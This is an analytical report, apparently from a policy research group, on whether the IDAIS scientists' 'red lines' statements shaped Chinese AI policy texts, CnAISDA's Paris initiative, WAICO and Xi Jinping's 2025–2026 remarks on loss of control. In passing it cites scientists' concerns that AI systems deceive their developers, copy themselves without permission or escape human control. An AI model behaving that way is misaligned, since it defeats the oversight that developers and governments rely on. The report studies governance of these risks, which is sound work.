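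The timing allows for influence, since Party leaders had probably begun drafting by March but still had time to add a line. The case falls short on the wording check because the clause contains no prohibition and nothing peculiar to the Beijing statement. The clause also has likelier sources. In November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, China and 28 other parties had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a government text on the risks of the most advanced AI. Chinese regulators had also required safety or security evaluations of some algorithms since their first AI rules, though mainly to control content. The plenum clause is therefore graded "compatible".

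The term "red line" also need not have come from the Beijing meeting. In January 2024, two months earlier, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year. Li was applying a standard official term to a demand that Xi had made before the Oxford statement came out, though he could in principle have taken the term from that statement, which had used it less than three months earlier. If anything, Li's remark would have made the Chinese participants comfortable with the phrase "red lines" in March.

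A few weeks before the plenum, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced another text, the "Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance" (Concordia AI, 2024). He did so at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed event held in Shanghai every July. The declaration calls for preventing people from using AI for hacking and keeping it from terrorists. This overlaps with the red line on cyberattacks, but that line covers attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. China's UN ambassador had also warned about terrorists using AI a year earlier.

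At the same conference, ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, a term that sounds similar to "red lines". But when a Chinese official spoke that year of maintaining such bottom lines, he wanted to prevent leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. An official can support bottom lines of this kind without having a view on whether a model might copy itself.

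### The Shanghai dialogue and the plan published a day later

The scientists were more worried by the time they met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Their earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but the Shanghai statement concerned deceptive behaviour that they believed some systems already showed.

The signatories asked for safety tests by developers, systems with safeguards built in from the start, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", which IDAIS explains as limits on actions that AI must never take. They also asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. "Verifiable" means one country could check whether another was respecting the limits. The emphasis on actions is a slight change from the Beijing statement, where most of the red lines concerned abilities, and it makes monitoring after release more important.

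The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom the organisers again do not name. The organisers say the scientists emphasised a coordinated global approach to AI deception, but this time do not report how the officials reacted.

Two other meetings around that time are better documented, because the Chinese side issued short official summaries and the officials are named. Before the conference, Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, were also there. CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) dates Schmidt's meeting with Chen to the Thursday (24 July). During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology, which Xue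 Lan's committee advises.

The readouts are bland. Chen said that Shanghai promoted "scientific innovation alongside safety governance", and his guests agreed that progress had to be balanced with safety. Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control", which Chinese officials had been saying for years. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, the main theme of his public speeches that week, but notes that neither readout lists the risks discussed.

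The meeting with Chen is nonetheless the strongest evidence of access in this case, because one of the founders of the dialogues met a member of the Politburo in the same week as a dialogue. It does not show that Chen received the statement. The scientists were still meeting on 25 July, so they may not have finished the text when Chen met Schmidt and Mundie, neither of whom signed it.

On 26 July, Li Qiang opened the conference, and the organisers published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a thirteen-point plan for international cooperation. Much of it concerns infrastructure, data, energy and help for developing countries. It addresses safety mainly in the tenth point. The table compares proposals from the Shanghai statement and the Venice statement of September 2024 with the closest phrases in the plan.

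| Proposal from the dialogues | Nearest phrase in the Action Plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Global red lines that countries can verify (Shanghai) | "explore categorized and tiered management approaches" | Sorts AI by risk and forbids nothing |
| Testing by developers before release and monitoring afterwards (Shanghai) | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" | No duty on developers and no consequence for failing |
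| Systems that are safe by design (Shanghai) | "implement secure development standards" | Could refer to ordinary software security |
| Agreements between states on emergency preparedness (Venice) | "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" | No agreement between states and no threshold for action |
| Mutual recognition of national safety frameworks (Venice) | "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" | Appears under help for developing countries |

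None of the plan's thirteen points prohibits an AI system from doing anything. The plan also does not cover systems that deceive their developers, the main subject of the Shanghai statement.

A closer resemblance would still have been weak evidence, because the foreign ministry had posted the full text in English by the end of the day after the dialogue ended. The Shanghai statement therefore fails the timing check, and its grade is "no sign".

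The Venice statement is a fairer comparison because it came ten months before the plan. Its signatories asked for incident reporting, contingency plans and mutual recognition of safety frameworks, all of which have rough counterparts in the plan. Xue Lan and Fu Ying both signed it, and either could have mentioned it to former colleagues or to officials they advise. But the Third Plenum had already placed AI safety among China's emergency-response tasks two months before Venice, and in April 2025 Xi called for applying emergency management to AI. Mutual recognition of tests is also a common aim in trade and standards policy. The resemblance is therefore only "compatible" with influence from Venice.

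Concordia AI also doubts how much the plan will change in practice. The conference issued it, rather than the central government directly, and no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. Officials at the conference would have heard about red lines even without IDAIS, because Schmidt proposed them from the main stage.

### "Global public good": a phrase that may have started in China

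In Venice, the signatories wrote that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good", and the statement took its title from that phrase. In economics, a public good is hard to withhold from anyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, so governments often pay for them. A reader who later found the phrase in a Chinese document might assume it came from the dialogues.

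Two months earlier, at the World AI Conference in July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report that used nearly the same phrase. Sheehan describes the laboratory's co-authors as influential policy advisers. They wanted governments to fund the products of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, and to share them through an international network of safety institutions.

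If the phrase passed from China to the dialogues, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, two research scientists from the laboratory who signed the Venice statement in September, likely brought it. The same four checks, applied in this direction, show access, a distinctive phrase and the right order of dates. That is enough for a "textual match", although Western participants also knew the economics and could have suggested the phrase themselves.

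The Venice signatories proposed a more demanding version of the idea than the Chinese report, which was about sharing tools. Their recommendations, reprinted by Gardels, also include an international body that would check whether states had adopted minimum safety measures and might make access to markets depend on compliance. A government willing to pay for a library of safety tests could still refuse an inspection.

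Many of the same people continued to discuss the idea. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) developed it the following March in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Their co-authors included Sheehan, Brian Tse and Robert Trager, an Oxford scholar who had signed the statements in Beijing and Venice. The phrase has passed through so many joint projects that it is nearly impossible to attribute it to either side.

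Chinese officials have mostly used "international public good" to describe AI itself, as in the opening of the 2025 Action Plan and Li Qiang's speech. Used this way, the phrase implies that rich countries should stop keeping AI from poor ones. An official who uses it in this sense has not accepted the argument made in Venice, that safety is the public good and governments should therefore pay for research that prevents disasters.

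### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In his July 2025 speech, Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation to promote innovation, spread the benefits of AI and coordinate governance. The Shanghai signatories had just asked for an international body with a different purpose, to coordinate the verification of red lines. China had been calling for an international AI institution under the United Nations since 2023, so Li's proposal can be explained without the dialogues.

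Chinese diplomats then promoted the idea abroad. On 24 September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke to the UN Security Council about AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, he called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to keep AI from terrorists and criminals. The next day he presented the new organisation as a complement to the UN's own AI bodies. His position on weapons was about as close as he came to a red line, but it concerned how armies use AI, while the five red lines mostly concern what AI systems might do by themselves.

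At the same session, Michael Kratsios of the White House said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Any Chinese diplomat who favoured verifiable global red lines would have had to expect US opposition.

Two months later, a UN commission on science and technology collected national contributions on AI. China (2025) opened its contribution with the text of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which was older than the first of the four statements IDAIS had published by then.

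On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the number of founding members as 29. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

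The founding agreement is the natural place to look for a prohibition, because it is a treaty and its drafters had a year to write it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes:

- to develop AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create a fair environment for developing AI;
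- to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries;
- to address the risks of AI together, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions, such as training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and aligning technical standards and governance rules. Magliveras describes no provision in the agreement that forbids a capability or behaviour, requires developers to prove that a system is safe, or sets up inspections. The restriction to civilian AI also excludes the autonomous weapons that Ma had warned the Security Council about.

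The organisation's announced priorities are even further from red lines. SESEC lists them as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, argues that WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. The grade for WAICO's founding texts is "no sign".

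The conference that opened the next day, where Xi spoke of loss of control, produced somewhat stronger language. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian (2026), repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control and adds that leading companies should equip large language models with "necessary guardrails". It also warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.

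Three months earlier, the London signatories had asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks as a common threat, so they may have influenced the warning about infrastructure. But DigiChina notes that China and the United States were by then taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. This is a more obvious explanation for the warning, since Chinese officials did not need scientists to draw their attention to the subject.

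The statement's passage on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, is closer to a red line than anything else in these texts. Agents "must" operate with "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and their actions must be traceable. An agent that copied itself without permission would break both this rule and the first of the five red lines. But an agent that spent too much of its owner's money could also break this rule, because the drafters did not specify what the boundaries are or who sets them. China's internet regulator, the CAC, issued its own initiative on governing agents at the time of the conference, and that initiative is a more likely source for the passage than a dialogue. The passage is also graded "compatible".

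WAICO could still adopt prohibitions later. Magliveras thinks it might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, and its Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if it fails to reach consensus. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Because China is a member, a red line adopted there could reach Chinese developers. But the United States is not a member, and most of the other members have little capacity to build the systems that worried the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai.

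## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes and its Paris text

In February 2025, five months after the Venice dialogue, the new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented a six-point initiative on AI safety in Paris. The initiative calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Its wording is much closer to the dialogues than anything in the Third Plenum's decision or the 2025 Action Plan. But CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions in which Yao and Xue are leading figures, and it is unclear how much authority the government has given it.

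### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both were government bodies that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member, though a few Chinese experts joined some sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). It is unclear whether the organisers excluded China or Chinese officials were slow to found an institute.

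Some Chinese experts wanted China to have its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes. When Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly, according to Singer and colleagues. The Third Plenum's line on AI safety raised expectations a month later, and several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claiming to represent a national body appeared. Zeng Yi was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, showed the United Nations a slide about a similarly named research network in September, and later led the new Beijing institute.

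Several Chinese institutions already did parts of an AI safety institute's work, so none was the obvious counterpart. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest, recommended five institutions to foreign governments looking for a partner: CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, the standards committee TC260 for standards, and the Beijing Academy of AI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation.

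CnAISDA spared the government from choosing a winner. It is a coalition of existing institutions, as are its Canadian and French counterparts, and it has eight known members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and another of the industry ministry's think tanks, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

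The new Beijing and Shanghai institutes are not members, although Zeng is included through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CCID is a surprising choice because it mostly works on industrial development. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. TC260, the committee that issues China's AI Safety Governance Framework, is also not a member, so it has no formal tie to the initiative.

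Tsinghua is clearly at the centre of CnAISDA. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and Xue's and Yao's institutes organised its launch on 11 February 2025, an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue chaired the event and Yao spoke, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Fu Ying was not listed on CnAISDA's website, but she promoted the association at another event in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article.

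### The Paris initiative beside the dialogue statements

CnAISDA shared its "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development" at the launch. The table compares each part with the closest earlier text.

| Part of the initiative | Main content | Closest earlier text | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Countries want to cooperate on AI safety despite geopolitical tensions, and have founded safety institutes | Venice statement | Very close |
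| Point 1 | Governance centred on the UN, with a role for safety institutes; means to stop dangerous models | Chinese diplomacy for the UN's role; Beijing statement for dangerous models | Very close on dangerous models |
| Point 2 | Joint action against disinformation, terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Chinese official statements of 2023 | Close to those, not to the dialogues |
| Point 3 | Scientific consensus on risks and red lines; early warning; more spending on safety research | Venice and Beijing statements | Very close |
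| Point 4 | Sharing of information about standards, regulation and research | None in particular | General |
| Point 5 | International research networks and expert panels on risk | Beijing statement, on a global technical network | Loose |
| Point 6 | Help for developing countries | Chinese AI diplomacy | Close to that, not to the dialogues |

The third point is the most striking because the Paris initiative presents two ideas in the same order and nearly the same words as the IDAIS statement from Venice. The Venice signatories wrote that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", and in the next sentence asked for early-warning thresholds. The English version of the Paris initiative proposes to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to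 humans".

The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues print alongside the English, has no thresholds. It calls for cooperation to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems. This is a much weaker demand, because a laboratory can check whether its model has reached a threshold, but the Chinese sentence does not specify who would give the warning, on what evidence, or what would happen next. Chinese diplomats had been asking for risk warnings since July 2023.

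Elsewhere the Chinese version is closer to the dialogues than the English version is. It calls for "further" (进一步) scientific consensus, as the Venice statement does, while the English omits the word. A better example is in the first point. The IDAIS Beijing statement called for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The English version of the Paris text refers to their "proliferation and operation", but the Chinese uses 分发 (distribution) and 手段 (means, or levers), which makes it nearly a translation of the Beijing phrase. The Paris text would give these levers to "the international community" instead of national governments, and it leaves out the compulsory registration that was supposed to provide them.

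It is unclear why the two versions differ. Much of the English reads like a translation from Chinese, but it mentions thresholds, which the current Chinese text does not. Perhaps an earlier draft contained them, or someone who knew the Venice statement added them to the English. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home, but Tsinghua's English account of the launch uses both orders, so the difference may be partly carelessness.

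The initiative also leaves out the most demanding parts of the dialogue statements. It adopts the Venice proposal that scientists should agree on red lines, but includes none of the five that many of the same scientists had already agreed on in Beijing. It also would not require developers to prove that their systems are safe, or deny market access to countries that fail an audit.

### Applying the four checks

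The names of the Paris text's drafters are not public, but they would have had easy access to the Beijing and Venice statements. Yao and Xue, who launched CnAISDA, had signed both, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI also had ties to the dialogues.

The timing fits as well, with eleven months between the Beijing statement and the launch, and five between Venice and the launch.

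The wording is distinctive, although some of the ideas have other possible sources. The preamble credits safety institutes with "evaluation, research, and standard setting", which resembles a phrase in the Venice statement. Singer and colleagues point out that it also resembles the functions Britain gave its own institute in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed yellow warning lines and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before Venice. Either could have given the drafters the idea of a warning before a red line. But none of these sources explains why whole phrases from two IDAIS statements appear in a single document.

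The preamble may refer to the dialogues. It mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", and IDAIS had called its Beijing and Venice texts consensus statements. Yao also said at the launch that the international scientific community had reached a consensus. But neither the preamble nor the published summary of his speech names IDAIS.

The grade is therefore "textual match", the strongest for any Chinese text on AI risk considered so far. It covers only the step from the dialogues to CnAISDA, which was a small one because some of the same people were involved in both. It does not establish whether the wording then reached the state.

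Fu wrote that the network was "established with government support", and the Tsinghua account makes the same claim, but no official had publicly confirmed this at the time. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to do so. His confirmation is strong evidence that CnAISDA is more than a private group of professors. However, a government can support a network without approving everything it publishes, and Huo is not reported to have endorsed the initiative.

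Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented the government at the Paris summit that week, attending on Xi's behalf. He called for international cooperation that promotes development while safeguarding AI security, and referred to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) does not mention red lines or thresholds in its summary of the speech. The speech would have been a natural place to adopt either if the government had wanted to.

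### What the association has done since

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time employees. Some months later, the same three researchers reported in a follow-up article for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that this had not changed and that the website still had no Chinese version. They also wrote that the founding document "establishes" early-warning thresholds, but even its English text only asks others to set them.

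Most of the association's known activity is meetings. In July 2025 it organised the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, a three-hour event with speeches by officials. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. An updated set of voluntary company commitments was also released there. CAICT and its industry alliance had launched the original set before CnAISDA existed.

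At the 2026 conference, it held a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) puts attendance at more than 70, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named loss of control over long tasks as one of three main categories of risk, and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety evaluation. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. China's own had been launched seventeen months earlier, and the account names the same eight members as in 2025.

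The member institutions do the testing under their own names. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and began another round of tests in 2026 (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI). In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. But he finds little public evidence that it can legally demand to see a company's model before release, or that its results affect whether regulators approve one. A threshold agreed by scientists would have little force in China unless some body had that power.

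Foreign institutes have attended CnAISDA's events, but there is no public record of a joint test with it or of its admission to the international network. Cooperation became riskier for Americans in March 2025, when the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List. The listing restricts trade with the academy but does not forbid all contact. Singapore had earlier worked with the academy on finding weaknesses in AI systems, so foreign governments can deal with CnAISDA's members directly.

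As of late 2026, no Chinese ministry is known to have quoted the Paris initiative or adopted its proposal on early warning.

### A lever at home or a seat abroad

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of advisers who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. They expect it to have an effect mainly by giving these advisers more standing, rather than through its own work. When Yao speaks to an official about loss of control, he now does so as a leading figure in a government-backed network as well as a famous professor. They also suggest that the group may be influencing Xi's thinking. The safety plenary gives this view some support, because it put advisers, a deputy mayor of Shanghai and an official from the planning agency on one programme.

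Triolo is also fairly optimistic. He argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because China often governs important technologies through overlapping organisations. On this view, CnAISDA's lack of staff matters less than the growing skill of its members.

The less flattering interpretation is that the government mainly wanted a representative at international meetings. CnAISDA describes its task as representing China in dialogue with other institutes, and its website was only in English when it debuted in Paris. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by an attendee, calls it a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the government may not yet have decided what it wants. The article also reports that the Chinese delegation saw the American-led network of institutes as an attempt to set rules without China. That would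 have been reason enough to create a counterpart, whatever officials thought about rogue AI. Singer and colleagues themselves think that wanting to join global discussions probably explains most of the government's support.

So far the second interpretation explains the record better. The Third Plenum had called for a system to supervise AI safety, but CnAISDA, which appeared seven months later, was a platform for talking to foreigners. In 2026 people close to China's regulators still told Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the same collection, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. If CnAISDA had gained a strong influence on domestic policy, one would expect it to have a budget or the power to test models by now, or a ministry document to have used its language.

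The two interpretations are compatible, since the advisers may have won their platform by offering the government something it wanted abroad. The platform may keep its diplomatic value even now that China has founded WAICO. No major Western democracy has joined WAICO, so Chinese officials still need a counterpart such as CnAISDA if they want to discuss dangerous models with the British or American institutes.

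## Politburo briefings and Xi Jinping's warning about loss of control

On 25 April 2025, ten weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told his colleagues that China needed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the advisers behind CnAISDA might be influencing the country's leaders. In July 2026 Xi went further, speaking publicly about preventing loss of control (失控). But none of the four best-known advisers lectured at the two earlier study sessions where Xi used similar language, and much of that language is standard in Chinese disaster management.

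### How a study session works

Hu Jintao began the current series of sessions in December 2002, shortly after he became general secretary. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* describes the format that most of them follow. An expert explains the topic and offers "work recommendations" (工作建议), the members ask questions and discuss it, and the general secretary closes with a speech. The meeting takes about two hours.

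The lecturer has much less freedom than a professor at a seminar. The party's Central Policy Research Office chooses the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), a background brief from the National University of Singapore. Party staff then choose an expert and help prepare the lecture. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, reports that a professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and that there can be three dress rehearsals. The lecture is therefore unlikely to contain surprises, and the expert may have more opportunity for influence while preparing it with the party's central staff than while delivering it.

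Xi has invited fewer scholars and more officials than Hu did, and some sessions have no lecturer. According to the Singapore brief, Xi increasingly uses the sessions to push through his own ideas. Even under Hu, they were not meant to produce immediate policy. Yiyi Lu, in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, calls their effect "indirect, slow to materialize, and hard to measure".

Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session can become instructions. In 2021, the industry ministry quoted what he said at a 2019 session in its blockchain guidelines. A new phrase in Xinhua's summary is therefore worth noticing, whoever suggested it. Its source is hard to identify because the party publishes neither the lecture nor the expert's recommendations.

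### Zheng Nanning and the April 2025 session

Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the April 2025 lecture. He is not among the signatories of the first four dialogues. He has also worked on robotics and industrial automation, and was a chief scientist in the 863 Program, one of the state's main technology programmes. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the party chose him because this background matched what Xi wanted from AI, and suggests that the session was a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's success after its models attracted worldwide attention that January.

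Most of what Xi said was about catching up. According to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation published by the American think tank CSIS, he called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, wider use of AI in industry, and more training of talent. He dealt with risk in two sentences. He said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and that China should hurry to improve its laws and ethical standards and "build a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system" (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The published summary does not contain the word 失控 ("loss of control").

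This was the Politburo's second study session on AI. The first was in 2018, and ChinaTalk's contributor finds Xi's language on risk much more specific in 2025. The contributor concludes that Yao and Xue's thinking was "clearly" resonating at the top of the party. That is too confident, because neither man gave the lecture and nobody outside the party knows what Zheng recommended.

Three months later, Zheng did raise a danger close to the first red line. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2025, he said that AI was beginning to show a capacity for self-improvement and that once it controlled its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but sacrifice human oversight. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening ceremony, considered his remarks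 notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo and had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI.

The safety material took up one slide of a talk about AI systems that understand goals and make their own plans. Zheng may not have given the Politburo the same warning in April. He could have formed the view afterwards, or left it out of a lecture that party staff had reviewed. He had thought about the dangers of technology before. According to ChinaTalk's profile, he called AI a double-edged sword and said that people had used technology to cause disasters. Also according to the profile, he regarded giving machines self-awareness as one of the field's great challenges, which suggests that he was not preoccupied with keeping them under control.

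ChinaTalk's contributor also finds it encouraging that both experts who had lectured the Politburo on AI were vocal about its risks. The other was Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture and co-authored a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. But the paper came three years after the lecture, so it is poor evidence of what he told the leaders. He also told the 2024 World AI Conference that artificial general intelligence was a distant possibility.

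### The phrase missing from the January 2026 summary

The Politburo's session on 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", which Xi said included quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the lecture.

Yu has closer ties to the dialogues than Zheng does. His institution, CAICT, belongs to CnAISDA. In July 2025, Yu spoke at the association's safety session, and his colleagues Wei Kai and Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement. The access check is easier to pass in January 2026 than in April 2025 because the head of an institution that employs two signatories spoke to the Politburo and gave it recommendations.

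The summary published the next day contained little about danger. Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) and to regulate new industries without stifling them, as translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

Four months later, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Xi's speech from the session. Li (2026), in *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*, dates the issue to 1 June. In this longer text, Xi repeated the 2025 formula on monitoring, warning and response. He said the system should help officials anticipate new kinds of risk, and named technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

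Xi was talking about future industries in general, so 技术失控 ("loss of control over technology") could refer to an accident with an engineered organism or to an AI system. Nothing links the phrase to Yu's lecture. Yu's best-known public warning, at CnAISDA's session, was about people misusing AI to make weapons.

But anyone who had only the January summary would have wrongly concluded that Xi did not mention loss of control. He may also have used the term in April 2025, in a part of the speech that Xinhua did not report.

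### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted the speech in Chinese and English. The second of the speech's four main points is about risk, and Xi returned to the subject at the end. The table lists his main phrases on safety beside earlier official uses of the same language.

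| Chinese text | Official English | Earlier official use |
|---|---|---|
| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | Xi at the study sessions of April 2025 and January 2026 |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | Zhang Jun at the UN in July 2023, on safety as a bottom line |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | The 2021 ethical norms and Xi's initiative of October 2023 |
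| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Xi in January 2026, about new technologies in general |

Only the last phrase is really new. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's forum on the conference that this is the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving.

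The Chinese sentence is vaguer than the English. A more literal translation is that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to guard against 失控 (loss of control). Xi did not specify who might lose control of what, or how. MIRI summarises the passage as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is a reasonable interpretation, because Xi had demanded human control earlier in the speech, but he did not describe an escape.

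He also used a less familiar pair of terms, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI governance and wrote for the collection by Graylin and colleagues, thinks the distinction overlaps with one that Western researchers make between systems that are hard to control and people who misuse them. Arcesati thinks it may be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in model design. Neither claims that Xi has adopted the theory behind the red lines, which holds that a capable system might deceive its makers or seek power.

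Reactions at the conference were warmer. Triolo, in the same collection as Loke, calls Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking and reports that a leading safety researcher quipped that the comments "could have been written by me". Xi did not say what AI systems must never do, however. He mentioned a bottom line (底线) without defining it and did not use the term "red line". After his remarks on risk, he objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, presumably meaning the United States.

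### Where "monitoring, warning and response" comes from

The formula that Xi repeated includes 风险预警 ("risk warning"), a term that China's UN ambassador had applied to AI in July 2023, before any IDAIS statement existed. Xi had also used it in 2025. The formula looks similar to the Venice statement of September 2024, in which the scientists asked for early-warning thresholds and for agreements between states on emergency preparedness. The two look closer in English because the English text of Xi's 2026 speech has "early warning" in place of "risk warning".

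ChinaTalk's contributor instead compares Xi's 2025 remarks with CnAISDA's Paris initiative, quoting the initiative's request for "early warning thresholds". This comparison has the same weakness, since the Chinese version of the initiative does not mention thresholds and Xi has not publicly asked for any.

The vocabulary comes more obviously from China's management of floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents. On 29 November 2019 the Politburo held a study session on emergency management. According to China Daily's bilingual report, Xi called for better "risk assessment, monitoring and early warning". In Xinhua's Chinese account (2019), he asked for stronger "monitoring and warning" (监测预警) and a better response to sudden incidents (突发事件响应), which is nearly the AI formula without the word "technology".

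Chinese leaders still use these words routinely, including in disaster instructions for which no one would look for a foreign source. On the morning of Xi's Shanghai speech, part of a mountainside collapsed in Chongqing and buried a number of people. Xi instructed officials to strengthen 监测预警, and the national disaster committee launched an "emergency response" (应急响应). *2026世界人工智能大会机器人亮点纷呈* (2026), a newspaper page from two days later, reports this alongside a photograph of the conference's robots.

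Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* points out that the Third Plenum listed AI safety alongside natural disasters in 2024, which gave officials an obvious reason to extend the vocabulary to AI. The formula is graded "compatible". Xi is not known to have asked for such a system for AI before the Venice statement, which Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed, but he could easily have taken the idea from his own disaster officials.

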